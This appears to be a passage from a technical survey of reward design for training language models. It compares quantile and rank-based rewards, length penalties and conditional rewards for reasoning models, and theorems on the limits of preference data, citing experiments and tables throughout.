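Training can now adjust the model towards these targets one answer at a time. It does not need paired answers or new answers generated by the model along the way, so a designer can use a stored collection of answers.

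When β is 0.1, each increase of 0.1 in the quantile reward multiplies an answer's ideal probability by e, or about 2.7. As with the CDF reward, a given improvement in score raises the reward more where the comparison scores are close together.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each of four methods. DPO and SimPO learn from which of two answers scored higher, while REBEL learns from the difference between the scores. The table gives win rates in AlpacaEval 2, a test in which a language model judges chat answers against those of a fixed opponent. The rates are corrected for the judge's preference for long answers.

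| Starting model and training data | Quantile rewards | SimPO | DPO | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6 | 49.2 | 47.7 | 46.3 |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8 | 47.0 | 39.4 | 39.5 |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4 | 44.0 | 42.1 | 40.7 |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 31.5 |

The results for Llama are strong, but those for Mistral are mixed. Without the correction for length, quantile rewards came third of the four methods on Mistral with Magpie-Air, at 46.6 per cent against 49.9 for SimPO. On LeetCode programming problems, the raw reward was the share of tests passed. The model trained on quantile rewards passed 32.7 per cent of tests, compared with 30.2 for DPO and 20.9 before training.

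REBEL is the most relevant comparison because it uses the size of the raw scores. Quantile rewards did better than REBEL on all four rows, but REBEL also trains on pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using ranks instead of scores. Matrenok and colleagues did not compare their method with GRPO.

The best models trained on Magpie-Air used only one reference answer per prompt, and those trained on UltraFeedback used three. With one reference answer, the estimated reward is 1 if the training answer scores at least as high and 0 otherwise. More reference answers added little on Magpie-Air because its training answers came from a stronger model than the reference model. When the training answers came from the reference model, performance kept improving with more reference answers.

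### Choosing a curve for the way answers are used

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same quantity, the calibrated reward, which is the share of the original model's answers that an answer beats, with ties counting half. A model's average calibrated reward is therefore its win rate against the original model. Maximising this average, with the usual KL penalty, is the right aim for a designer who wants the model to win as many of these comparisons as possible.

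That aim changes when the result depends on more than one random answer. Some services generate several answers and show only the one that scores highest. Someone trying to get harmful output from a model can try many times and needs to succeed only once. Balashankar and colleagues therefore transform the calibrated reward with a function chosen to suit how people will use the model.

An invented example shows why one ranking can need different curves. One model always gives answers that beat 70 per cent of the original model's answers. Another model's answers beat 95 per cent of them half the time and 20 per cent the other half. The table lists each model's win rate against the original model when both get the same number of attempts.

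| What counts | Steady model | Variable model |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 70% | 57.5% |
| The best of four answers | 24% | 76% |
| The worst of four answers | 99% | 62% |

The variable model is much better if users see only the best answer, and the steady one is better if the worst answer matters. Balashankar and colleagues report that suitable curves improved win rates by up to 3 to 8 per cent in tests of this kind. Without a curve, the calibrated reward matched the best existing methods on ordinary win rates. The designer has to specify how people will use the answers, but no longer has to choose how much each extra point of the raw score is worth.

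### Bad scores, real gaps and ties

Ranks are most useful when the order of the scores is reliable but their sizes aren't. For example, a reward model might compress the differences between good answers, or occasionally give the best answer a score that is far too high. Ranks don't help when the order is wrong.

Using ranks does harm when the gaps between scores reflect real differences in quality. Suppose three answers are accurately scored 0, 8 and 9. GRPO gives them advantages of −1.41, 0.58 and 0.83, so it reinforces both good answers. GOPO gives them −2, 0 and 2, so it doesn't reinforce the answer that scored 8, although that answer is almost as good as the best one.

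GOPO's formula also gives every answer its own rank and has no rule for equal scores. If six of eight answers are correct and the reward is 1 or 0, the formula has to put the six in some arbitrary order. The last two of them get −0.29 and −0.86, so the model would learn to avoid two correct answers. Giving tied answers their average rank would fix this. Each correct answer would get 0.57 and each wrong one −1.71, almost the same as GRPO's 0.58 and −1.73. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) gives the pass-rate formula from which GRPO's values follow. Ranking therefore gains little when there are only two possible rewards.

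The simple formula for Z fails when many answers tie, because the quantile rewards are not evenly spread. For example, if 80 per cent of the reference model's answers are correct, every correct answer gets 1 and every wrong one gets 0.2. Matrenok and colleagues derive a separate formula for rewards with few possible values.

Some ties arise because the reward model misses real differences. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *GRRM*, found that reward models scoring translations one at a time often give several of them the same top score, even when their quality differs a lot. GRPO then has nothing to learn from. They instead trained a reward model that reads all the translations in a group together, explains how they compare, ranks them and gives scores that follow the ranking.

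Reading translations together also helped existing models. On difficult Chinese and English texts, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated an expert's translation above a weaker model's in 51 per cent of cases when it scored each separately and in 89 per cent when it saw both. Equal scores counted as failures, so part of the gain probably came from breaking ties rather than correcting a wrong order. Yang and colleagues then used their reward model's scores in ordinary GRPO, so the ranking improved the scores but did not replace them.

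When a reward has a few ordered grades, a designer can also keep the ties and split the scale into pass-or-fail questions. For a scale from 1 to 5, *ODRPO* (2026) uses questions such as "at least 2?" and "at least 3?". It calculates an advantage for each question, multiplies it by the distance between the two grades the question separates, and adds the results, so answers with the same grade get the same advantage. But the designer has to choose the distances between grades. With grades of 0, 1 and 5, the advantage for reaching the top grade counts four times as much as the advantage for reaching the middle one.

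## Reasoning models: correct answers first, short answers second

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. Developers often train one on problems with known solutions, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that a correct answer of 50 tokens (words or parts of words) then gets the same reward as one of 2,000. Long answers take more time and money to generate, so developers want the model to be correct first and brief second, the same kind of ordering as "result first, margin second" in Go.

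### A price per token

The weighted solution adds a term for length. *LEAD* (2026) gives the general form:

reward = λ₁ · correctness + λ₂ · length score

The ratio λ₂/λ₁ determines how much correctness the model should give up for brevity. Parmas, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *OrderGrad*, tested a typical version:

reward = c − 0.2 · L/3,072

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the answer's length in tokens, and 3,072 is the maximum length. Shortening an answer by half the maximum, or 1,536 tokens, therefore offsets a drop of ten percentage points in the chance of being correct.

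Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, used a reward with three terms, for correctness, length and format. With weights of 0.6 on correctness and 0.3 on length, their model solved 87.34 per cent of the school problems in the GSM8K test, using 93.5 tokens on average. Swapping the two weights lowered accuracy by about two points, to 85.37 per cent, and shortened the average answer by only about one token, to 92.3.

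The damage was probably limited because the length score rises until the answer reaches a target length and then falls, rather than simply favouring short answers. The target shrinks from 256 to 87 tokens during training. When every answer up to the target received full marks, accuracy on the harder MATH500 test fell from 37.4 to 30.8 per cent. A designer therefore has to choose the shape of the length score as well as its weight.

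Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, trained three models with several penalties at different strengths. One of these, the Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP), uses the reward

c − β · L · max(a, 1/G)

where a is the model's current accuracy on the question and G is the number of answers it writes. The penalty is therefore stronger on easy questions.

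In many tests, accuracy rose with average answer length, reached a peak, and then levelled off or fell. On the 2024 problems of AIME, a mathematics competition, the best ALP setting for a 4-billion-parameter model gave 24.7 per cent accuracy with about 6,600 tokens per answer. Without a penalty, the model reached 19.5 per cent with more than 12,000 tokens. Longer reasoning made the model's most common answer correct more often, but its individual answers also varied more.

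On the 2025 problems, the same model kept improving as its answers got longer, so no single penalty strength was best for both years. Nohara and colleagues add that the best strength varies between models and methods. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) instead chooses the sign of the length term for each question, rewarding longer or shorter answers depending on which are more accurate.

### How a small penalty takes over

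Parmas and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model with GRPO, which standardises rewards within a group of answers to the same question. The table shows averages over five tests. The last column shows the chance that at least one of 256 answers is correct.

| Training | One answer | 256 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 77.2% |
| GRPO, correctness only | 42.3% | 77.6% |
| GRPO with the length penalty | 15.7% | 33.1% |
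| OrderGrad, correctness only | 40.6% | 79.8% |
| OrderGrad with a length penalty | 40.3% | 77.8% |

With the penalty, GRPO produced a model that performed worse than the untrained one and gave extremely short answers. The ranking of answers did not cause this, since every correct answer earns at least 0.8, every wrong one earns at most 0, and a shorter answer always scores higher than a longer one that is equally correct.

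Standardising is a likely explanation. Suppose all four answers in a group are wrong and have 600, 800, 1,000 and 1,200 tokens. Their rewards range only from −0.039 to −0.078, but GRPO turns them into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. A weight of 0.002 would give the same advantages as 0.2, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the weight. If a model solves a question one time in 20, about 66 per cent of groups of eight contain no correct answer, and the model learns nothing from these groups except to write less.

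Lee and colleagues tested whether smaller weights are safer. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model with a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers and a separate length weight, β, for wrong ones. Before training, the model scored 88.8 per cent on MATH500 and used 5,553 tokens per answer.

| β | Accuracy, step 400 | Accuracy, step 1,200 | Tokens, step 1,200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, first run | 88.6% | 84.4% | 2,255 |
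| 0, second run | 87.8% | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | 87.8% | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | 88.0% | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | 86.8% | 66.2% | 1,453 |

They conclude that any continuous length penalty on wrong answers tends to cause collapse, however small its weight. This experiment is weak evidence for that, because one of the two runs with β at 0 also collapsed, and the formula they print penalises short wrong answers more than long ones, which is the opposite of what their explanation assumes. Nohara and colleagues penalised long wrong answers with ALP, and most of their runs trained successfully. However, their mathematics runs lasted at most 480 steps, while the collapses Lee and colleagues saw began at step 600 or later.

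The collapse with β at 0 could still have a similar cause. When every answer in a group is correct, their rewards differ only in the brevity bonus, and standardising cancels the bonus's weight here too.

OrderGrad avoids the collapse by applying each reward to only part of a group. In every set of four answers, it counts the correctness of the best two and the length of the longest two. An answer that is already among the two shortest gains nothing by being shorter. OrderGrad still uses a hand-set weight of 0.4 on length, so ranking determines which answers are penalized but not how large the penalty is. Parmas and colleagues tried only one penalty weight with GRPO, so their comparison doesn't show how well GRPO would do with a carefully tuned weight.

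Simple penalties sometimes work. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) subtracted up to 0.5 for length on a task with only two possible answers, and reported that this balanced accuracy and length surprisingly well.

### Sorting by correctness, length and quality

Niu, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Absolute to Relative*, replace the price per token with an ordering. Their method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), sorts each group of answers in three stages:

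1. Correct answers come before wrong ones.
2. Among correct answers, those in a shorter length band come first. Each band is 2,048 tokens wide.
3. Within a band, and among all wrong answers, a ranking model decides the order by quality.

The ranking model orders four answers at a time. Wrong answers have no length bands, so they can't move up by falling into a shorter band.

The bands work somewhat like slack between brevity and quality, because the method ignores differences in length within a band. But the edges are fixed, so answers of 100 and 2,000 tokens share a band, while answers of 2,000 and 2,100 tokens fall into different ones.

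Niu and colleagues turn the final places into rewards in two ways. The pure reward spaces them evenly, as GOPO does:

pure reward = (G − place)/(G − 1)

Here G is the number of answers in the group. The hybrid reward keeps the correctness score c and adds a bonus for rank:

hybrid reward = c + τ · tanh(G/place − 1)

The tanh function is 0 for last place and approaches 1 for the top places in a large group. With τ at 0.1, the bonus stays below 0.1, so it cannot lift a wrong answer above a correct one.

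An invented group of four shows the difference:

| Answer | Correct | Tokens | Ranking model's place | Final place | Pure reward | Hybrid reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 2,000 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.100 |
| B | Yes | 1,900 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 | 1.076 |
| C | Yes | 2,100 | 1 | 3 | 0.333 | 1.032 |
| D | No | 600 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Under the pure reward, C loses 0.333 compared with B for being 200 tokens longer, and D loses another 0.333 for being wrong. Under the hybrid reward, these differences are 0.044 and 1.032. The hybrid reward serves much the same purpose as the win bonus α in the opposition game. Ranks leave out a gap between results, and both restore it.

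Standardising turns the pure rewards into advantages of 1.34, 0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so training would make C less likely even though it is correct. The hybrid rewards become 0.64, 0.59, 0.50 and −1.73, so training would make all three correct answers more likely.

If D were also correct, it would move ahead of C, which is in a longer length band. Both rewards would then give D and C negative advantages. Under the hybrid reward, D would get −0.51 and C −1.35, because standardising would enlarge the small rank bonuses. Niu and colleagues therefore clip the advantages so that a correct answer never gets less than −0.001 and a wrong one never gets more than 0.001.

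*SmartThinker* (2026) deals with the same problem by limiting the weight on length so that no correct answer falls below its group's average reward. The limit is proportional to the share of wrong answers in the group. When every answer is correct, the limit is zero and the reward does not favor shorter answers.

### Accuracy and length in the tests

Niu and colleagues trained two DeepSeek models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, on about 16,000 mathematics and logic problems, and added more problems for the larger model. The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics tests and two logic tests, and average answer length. DAPO is a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong.

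| Model and training | Mathematics | Logic | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, before training | 52.3% | 7.4% | 10,050 |
| 1.5B, GRPO | 53.4% | 12.5% | 6,943 |
| 1.5B, DAPO | 54.0% | 17.6% | 9,536 |
| 1.5B, hybrid reward | 55.4% | 24.8% | 6,484 |
| 1.5B, pure reward | 55.5% | 18.8% | 6,727 |
| 8B, before training | 61.6% | 32.4% | 7,871 |
| 8B, GRPO | 62.9% | 54.3% | 6,567 |
| 8B, DAPO | 64.2% | 63.3% | 5,871 |
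| 8B, hybrid reward | 65.9% | 64.8% | 5,025 |
| 8B, pure reward | 64.1% | 61.9% | 5,287 |

The hybrid reward did better than the pure one on everything except mathematics with the smaller model, where they were almost equal. Niu and colleagues attribute this to the pure reward's lack of a correctness score. The pure reward uses correctness to sort answers but leaves out the size of the gap between correct and wrong ones. With the larger model, it was slightly less accurate than DAPO, though its answers were shorter.

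Sorting explains little of the reduction in answer length for the smaller model. GRPO without a reward for brevity cut the average from 10,050 to 6,943 tokens, probably because training cut off answers at 8,192 tokens. The hybrid reward shortened answers by another 7 per cent. For the larger model, the hybrid reward shortened them by 23 per cent compared with GRPO.

In a separate test with the smaller model, removing the length bands raised the average length from 6,013 to 6,317 tokens and changed accuracy by only 0.1 points. Removing the rule that correct answers come first lowered accuracy by 1.4 points.

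RLRR replaces one length weight with four settings: the band width, the size of the bonus (which the pure reward doesn't need), and the two clipping margins. It also needs a trained ranking model. The band width seems easier to choose than a length weight, because changing it from 512 to 2,048 tokens raised average mathematics accuracy only from 54.8 to 55.4 per cent. A bonus that was too large lowered accuracy, although clipping made the drop smaller.

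Niu and colleagues did not compare RLRR with any of the weighted length penalties described above, so their results don't show that sorting does better than a well-chosen penalty per token.

### Learning from groups that agree

Much of RLRR's advantage may come from questions that GRPO can't use because every answer in the group gets the same reward. The share of such questions rose above 60 per cent late in GRPO training. RLRR still ranks the answers to these questions, which adds about 9 per cent to computing time.

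The answers in a larger group are less likely to all agree, and the benefit of RLRR disappeared as groups grew. With eight answers per group, RLRR scored 55.3 per cent on the mathematics tests, against 54.3 for GRPO. With 16, both scored 55.4.

Niu and colleagues also tested how much the ranking model matters. They kept correct answers ahead of wrong ones but randomly ordered the answers within each class.

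| Order within each class | Average accuracy on four tests |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 36.3% |
| Random | 37.5% |
| Ranking model | 38.0% |

Random order produced 1.2 points of the 1.7-point gain, although it contains no information about quality. Clipping could be the reason, if it was used in this test. In a group of correct answers, clipping removes almost all the negative advantages and keeps the positive ones, so on average the model learns to repeat what it did. In a group of wrong answers, it learns to avoid what it did. But a more direct push of this kind, comparing GRPO's rewards with a fixed value of 0.5 instead of the group's average, lowered accuracy. No repeated training runs were reported, so differences of about a point could also be due to chance.

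They used the pure reward on writing tasks, where no program can check for a correct answer. Replacing the scores of two existing reward models with ranks raised overall quality from 72.9 to 73.6 and from 73.1 to 74.7. Their own ranking model raised it to 81.3, so better judgements of the answers helped much more than switching from scores to ranks.

### Paying for brevity only when the answer is correct

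A conditional reward is a simpler way to put correctness first. The model gets its length bonus only if the answer is correct. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, a paper from NVIDIA, write the general rule as

rₖ counts if rₗ ≥ t, and is 0 otherwise

where rₖ is the easier objective, rₗ is the more important one, and t is a threshold. They found that a model may concentrate on an easy objective even when the designer gives the harder one a much larger weight.

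Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a question if it uses its full allowance, and no chance if it gives up at once. The shortest possible answer earns a bonus of 0.1. If wrong answers can earn the bonus too, trying averages 0.05 and giving up averages 0.10. If only correct answers can earn it, trying still averages 0.05, but giving up earns nothing.

Liu and colleagues also standardise each reward separately before adding them. With two answers and two yes-or-no rewards, GRPO gives the same advantages whether the better answer meets one more objective than the other or two more. Their method gives advantages twice as large when the better answer meets two more. Because it applies the weight on length after standardising within the group, the weight also doesn't cancel when all the answers are correct.

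Liu and colleagues report up to 6.3 per cent higher accuracy on AIME than GRPO with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and more answers within the length limit. The hybrid form of RLRR beat GRPO by 1.8 points on AIME 2024 and 1.1 on AIME 2025 with a model of the same size. These gains aren't comparable, because Liu and colleagues trained GRPO on accuracy and length together, while Niu and colleagues trained it on correctness alone. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, GRPO's accuracy began to fall after about 400 steps.

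*Think Right* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also rewards brevity only in correct answers. In an early experiment, simply favouring shorter answers sharply reduced accuracy. The full method raised a 4-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 39.8 to 48.2 per cent and cut its answers from about 7,600 to 4,800 tokens. But the method also removes less important steps from the model's working during training, so these gains can't be attributed to the conditional reward alone.

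Other recent methods use the same condition. *ERR+* (2026) compares each answer's length with the group's average and gives no bonus to short wrong answers. *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation* (2026) makes its conciseness reward depend on correctness to limit reward hacking, but leaves out the condition when it trains GDPO for comparison. That is a harsh test of GDPO, because Liu and colleagues recommend such a condition when one objective is much easier than another.

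One run by Lee and colleagues collapsed despite the condition, so their final method also adjusts the bonus during training, lowering it when accuracy drops. The method cut the length of answers on MATH500 by 62 per cent while keeping accuracy close to the original model's.

A model trained with a conditional reward still maximises an average, so Liu and colleagues go too far when they say that such a reward forces the model to maximise the more important objective first. Suppose a careful way of answering is correct 90 per cent of the time and has a length score of 0.2, while a quick way is correct 85 per cent of the time and has a length score of 0.9. If a correct answer earns 1 plus 0.1 times its length score and a wrong answer earns nothing, the careful way earns 0.918 on average and the quick way earns 0.927, so the model learns the quick way. If the weight on length is 0.05 instead,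 the careful way earns 0.909 and the quick way 0.888, so the model learns the careful way.

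## When ranked answers cannot identify the best policy

A model often can't distinguish in advance between questions that need careful work and those that need a quick reply, so it has to use one way of answering for many different questions. People who judge its answers usually compare two answers to the same question. In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) prove that no training method can rely on such comparisons to find the best way of answering, even if the comparisons are unlimited and free of mistakes.

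### Three queries, one strategy

In Zhao and colleagues' smallest example, a model can use strategy A, B or C. It can't distinguish between three queries, so it must use the same strategy for all of them. Each answer has a utility, and the best strategy has the highest total utility. The table shows utilities reconstructed from the totals and scores they give. Both α and β are between 0 and 1, and β is more than 2α.

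| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − α |
| Query 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 − α |
| Query 3 | 0 | 1 | β |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2 − 2α + β |
| Borda score | 4 | 2 | 3 |

Ordinal tree search uses Borda count, a voting method, to compute its scores. Here each query gives 2 points to the strategy with the best answer, 1 to the second and 0 to the last. A wins by 4 points to 3, but C has the highest total utility. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.8, C's total is 2.6 and A's is 2.

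Another voting rule would not solve the problem. If α were 0.5 and β were 0.4, every query would rank the strategies as before, but C's total would be 1.4 and A would be the best choice. A trainer who sees only the rankings can't tell these two cases apart. This is the same difficulty as with lotteries, except that here the uncertainty is about which query comes next.

### Why reward models add up places

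Borda count matters here because standard training with human comparisons follows it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the proof for a reward model that uses the Bradley-Terry formula, has unlimited comparisons and can give every answer its own reward. When such a model fits the data as well as possible, each answer satisfies

actual average win rate = predicted average win rate

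where both averages are over randomly drawn rival answers. The predicted win rate rises with the answer's reward, so an answer that wins more often must have a higher reward. An answer's average win rate is its Borda score on a different scale. In the example, A wins four of its six comparisons, C three and B two.

An answer's win rate depends on which other answers it is compared with, as it did with the three drugs. Suppose the model in the example also had two slightly worse copies of C. There would then be five strategies, and a first place would be worth 4 points. C would come second on every query and score 9, while A would score 8, so C would win even though the order of A and C had not changed on any query. Halpern and colleagues note that language models easily produce such near-copies by paraphrasing. One remedy they describe gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours,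 but the designer must then decide how to measure closeness.

### A bound for every training method

Zhao and colleagues generalise the example to a simplified language model that has a set S of strategies from its original training. Further training teaches it to sort queries into a limited number of internal categories and to assign each category a strategy or a random mix of strategies.

Their theorem says that for any pretrained model and any training method that sees only comparisons, there is a utility function u for which

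max E[u(q, M\*(q))] / E[u(q, M(q))] ≥ c√|S|

M is the model the method produces, and the maximum is over every model M\* that training could have produced from the same starting point. E is the average over queries q, |S| is the number of strategies, and c is a positive constant. The bound means that the trained model can be worse than the best achievable one by a factor that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies. The bound is ten times as high with 10,000 strategies as with 100.

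Voting theorists call this ratio distortion. They use it to measure how far the winner of an election can fall short of the candidate who would have given voters the most utility in total. In the proof, the queries are the voters and the strategies are the candidates:

1. Split the queries into k groups, with k close to √|S|, so that the model can't tell the groups apart. Whatever categories it learns, they contain a similar mix of all the groups. If there are enough queries, some random split has this property.
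2. Let every query in group 1 rank strategy 1 first, every query in group 2 rank strategy 2 first, and so on. All queries rank the remaining strategies in the same fixed order.
3. Show these rankings to the training method, which returns a model. In each category, the model must use at least one of the k favourite strategies with probability 1/k or less.
4. Choose the utilities last. In each category, the group that favours the neglected strategy values it at almost 1 and all others at almost 0. Every other query values all strategies at about 1/|S|, with tiny differences that preserve its ranking.

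Suppose there are 100 strategies, ten equal groups and one category. The trained model averages at most about 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019. A model that always used the neglected strategy would average 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, which is 5.7 times as much.

Because the utilities are chosen after the method, the theorem proves that every method has a bad case. It does not estimate how much a typical method loses on real users' utilities.

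### What the theorem assumes

Training in this model changes which strategy the program uses but never teaches it a new one. Zhao and colleagues support this assumption with evidence that pretrained models already show reasoning behaviour and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well. They also assume that queries far outnumber both strategies and categories. If the model could recognise every query, it would need only the top-ranked strategy for each, and comparisons would be enough to identify it.

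This failure also requires utilities that can take many values. If every answer is either right or wrong and labellers can declare a tie, the better answer in any untied pair is worth exactly 1 more than the worse one, so comparisons identify the best strategy. Where success is close to yes or no, Zhao and colleagues suggest telling labellers to call a tie unless one answer is much better.

Zhao and colleagues' theorem holds even with one perfectly consistent labeller, because the queries take the place of disagreeing voters. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) had already measured distortion when a model has to serve users with different utilities.

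### What mistakes can reveal

When labellers sometimes choose the worse answer, how often they do so can reveal how close the two answers are. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, how often they prefer one answer depends on the difference in utility. If the formula is right and the noise is the same for every query, a trainer with enough repeated comparisons can work out all the differences, and the theorem no longer applies.

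Zhao and colleagues' second theorem covers a different version of Bradley-Terry noise, in which

P(a beats b) = u(a) / (u(a) + u(b))

Only the ratio of the utilities matters here. Two answers worth 0.9 and 0.1 give the same 90 per cent as two answers worth 0.009 and 0.001, so the trainer can't tell that the first query matters a hundred times as much. The worst-case loss then grows roughly in proportion to |S| instead of its square root. The loss is larger than in the first theorem, despite the extra information, because some queries can now have much less at stake than others. The first theorem holds even when every query's utilities add up to 1.

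Noise therefore helps only a trainer who knows how it depends on utility. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* warns that real comparisons may not follow the usual model of hidden quality scores. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, add that most datasets compare each pair of answers only once, which is not enough to estimate how often people prefer one to the other. They also argue that this frequency measures how widely people share a preference, not how much it matters. Nearly everyone prefers correct spelling to an obvious mistake and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, but the second difference matters far more.

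Labellers who make fewer mistakes can make the problem worse, because their choices reveal less about how much better one option is than another. Halpern and colleagues describe a result for people who disagree, give one comparison each and follow the usual formula with sharpness η, where a higher η means fewer mistakes. When utilities lie between 0 and 1 and η is large, any method can lose a factor of about η/2, and Borda count can lose a factor of at least about η.

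### Two kinds of missing information

Rankings within each query omit how the queries compare with one another and how large the differences are. A designer can supply either without the other.

A designer can fill the first gap by ranking all answers to all queries in a single total ordering, and sometimes that is enough to identify the better strategy. Suppose one strategy gives sound medical advice but misspells a birthday message, while another gives dangerous advice but spells the message correctly. Each gives the better answer to one query. If the ranking from best to worst is sound advice, correct message, misspelled message, dangerous advice, the first strategy has the higher total under any numbers that follow the ranking, because its better answer ranks above the other's better answer and its worse answer ranks above the other's worse one.

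The three-query example shows why a single ordering can still fail to identify the best strategy. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.8, C's answers are worth 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8. All three rank below the answers worth 1 and above those worth 0. Changing C's utilities to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 leaves all nine answers in the same order, ties included, but C's total falls from 2.6 to 0.8. A, with a total of 2, becomes the best strategy. To choose correctly, the designer needs to know whether C's gain on the third query outweighs its losses on the other two, which an ordering of single answers doesn't show.

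| Feedback | Puts queries on a common scale | Gives sizes of differences |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking within each query | No | No |
| Choices that depend on the ratio of utilities | No | Yes, within each query |
| One ordering of all answers to all queries | Yes | No |
| Choices that follow the usual formula, equally noisy everywhere | Yes | Yes |
| Valuations of each improvement on one scale | Yes | Yes |

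Whitfill and Slocum prove that adding a constant to every reward for one prompt never changes which model is best. A designer therefore needs to decide whether improving a poem is worth more than improving a proof, and by how much, but not whether a good poem is better than a good proof.

### Why backtracking might lose

Strategy C never gives the best answer to a query, but it does fairly well on all of them. Zhao and colleagues call it a compromise candidate. They expect comparisons to penalise robust strategies in the same way, especially backtracking, where a model rechecks or revises its work. Backtracking takes longer and is often unnecessary, but it can correct an answer that would otherwise be wrong.

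To test this, they took questions from the LiveBench and MATH collections and had Gemini 2.0 Flash write ten answers to each question. They then picked pairs of correct answers, one direct and one with backtracking, and asked another model to choose between them, first with standard labelling instructions and then with very short ones. The table shows the percentage of choices for the direct answer, then for the backtracking one.

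| Pair and judge | LiveBench, standard | LiveBench, short | MATH, standard | MATH, short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest direct, longest backtracking; Gemini 2.0 Pro | 52–41 | 70–30 | 78–22 | 94–6 |
| Shortest of each; Gemini 2.0 Pro | 56–44 | 70–30 | 72–28 | 78–22 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as judge | 74–19 | 78–19 | 72–28 | 78–22 |

The judges preferred the direct answer in every test, even when Zhao and colleagues compared the shortest answer of each kind. No human labellers took part. Some of these differences could be due to chance. The LiveBench percentages all match fractions of 27, which suggests that only 27 of the 50 questions produced a usable pair. A result of 56–44 would then be 15 choices against 12.

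Both answers in every pair were correct, so the test leaves out queries that only backtracking gets right. Suppose the direct strategy is right on 80 per cent of queries, and backtracking is right on those and another 10 per cent. If labellers choose the direct answer 72 per cent of the time when both are right, and always choose the correct answer when only one is right, the direct strategy wins 57.6 per cent of all comparisons and backtracking wins 32.4 per cent. Training would then favour the less accurate strategy. But if the direct strategy is right on only 40 per cent of queries and backtracking on 80 per cent, backtracking wins by 51.2 per cent to 28.8. The prediction is therefore most plausible for models that are already good at the task.

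The theorem gives little reason to expect robust strategies to be neglected most. The neglected strategy in its proof is specialized, very valuable for one group of queries and nearly worthless for the rest. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as tending to favour broadly acceptable answers over divisive ones. Borda count can still undervalue a compromise, as it does with C, because it gives the same credit for a close second as for a distant one.

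### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum prove their impossibility result with two models and two prompts. Model 1 gives the better answer to the first prompt and model 2 to the second. One developer cares more about the first prompt and another about the second, but both rank the answers to each prompt identically. Any algorithm given only these rankings must choose the same model for both developers, so it chooses the worse model for one of them. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' theorem, this result does not quantify the loss.

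They also collected the missing information. Five labellers stated, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers, how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. Whitfill and Slocum divided each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, so that someone who names large sums doesn't count for more. The labellers said that stating an amount took roughly 6 to 10 per cent longer than choosing an answer. The payments were hypothetical, and the method assumes that an improvement worth $5 matters exactly five times as much as one worth $1.

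Training then fits rewards r to the stated amounts w by minimising

(r(better answer) − r(worse answer) − w)²

over all pairs. Whitfill and Slocum used a version that adjusts the language model directly, as DPO does, and called it CDPO, where C stands for cardinal, meaning that the sizes of the numbers matter.

In one experiment, labellers compared two models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. A method was right if it favoured a model that the labeller liked at least as much as the other. CDPO was right in 90.3 per cent of 401 cases and DPO in 83.3 per cent. The two methods disagreed in 48 cases, of which CDPO was right in 44 and DPO in 16. These counts overlap because both methods were right when the labeller had no preference.

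In a second experiment, a reward model supplied the exact difference in quality for each pair, and CDPO reached a 50 per cent higher average reward than DPO. CDPO did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. But the same reward model also produced the final scores, so this shows the value of perfect measurements, not human ones.

The third experiment trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the real judgments.

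| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by stated value | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO was right about as often as DPO overall, but more often on the pairs that mattered most and less often on questions of style. We would expect this if the stated amounts changed the model's priorities. The evidence is modest, since most gains are only a few percentage points and the table has no margins of error. The 55 per cent increase in wins on Arena-Hard starts from a very low base.

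### People compare better than they score

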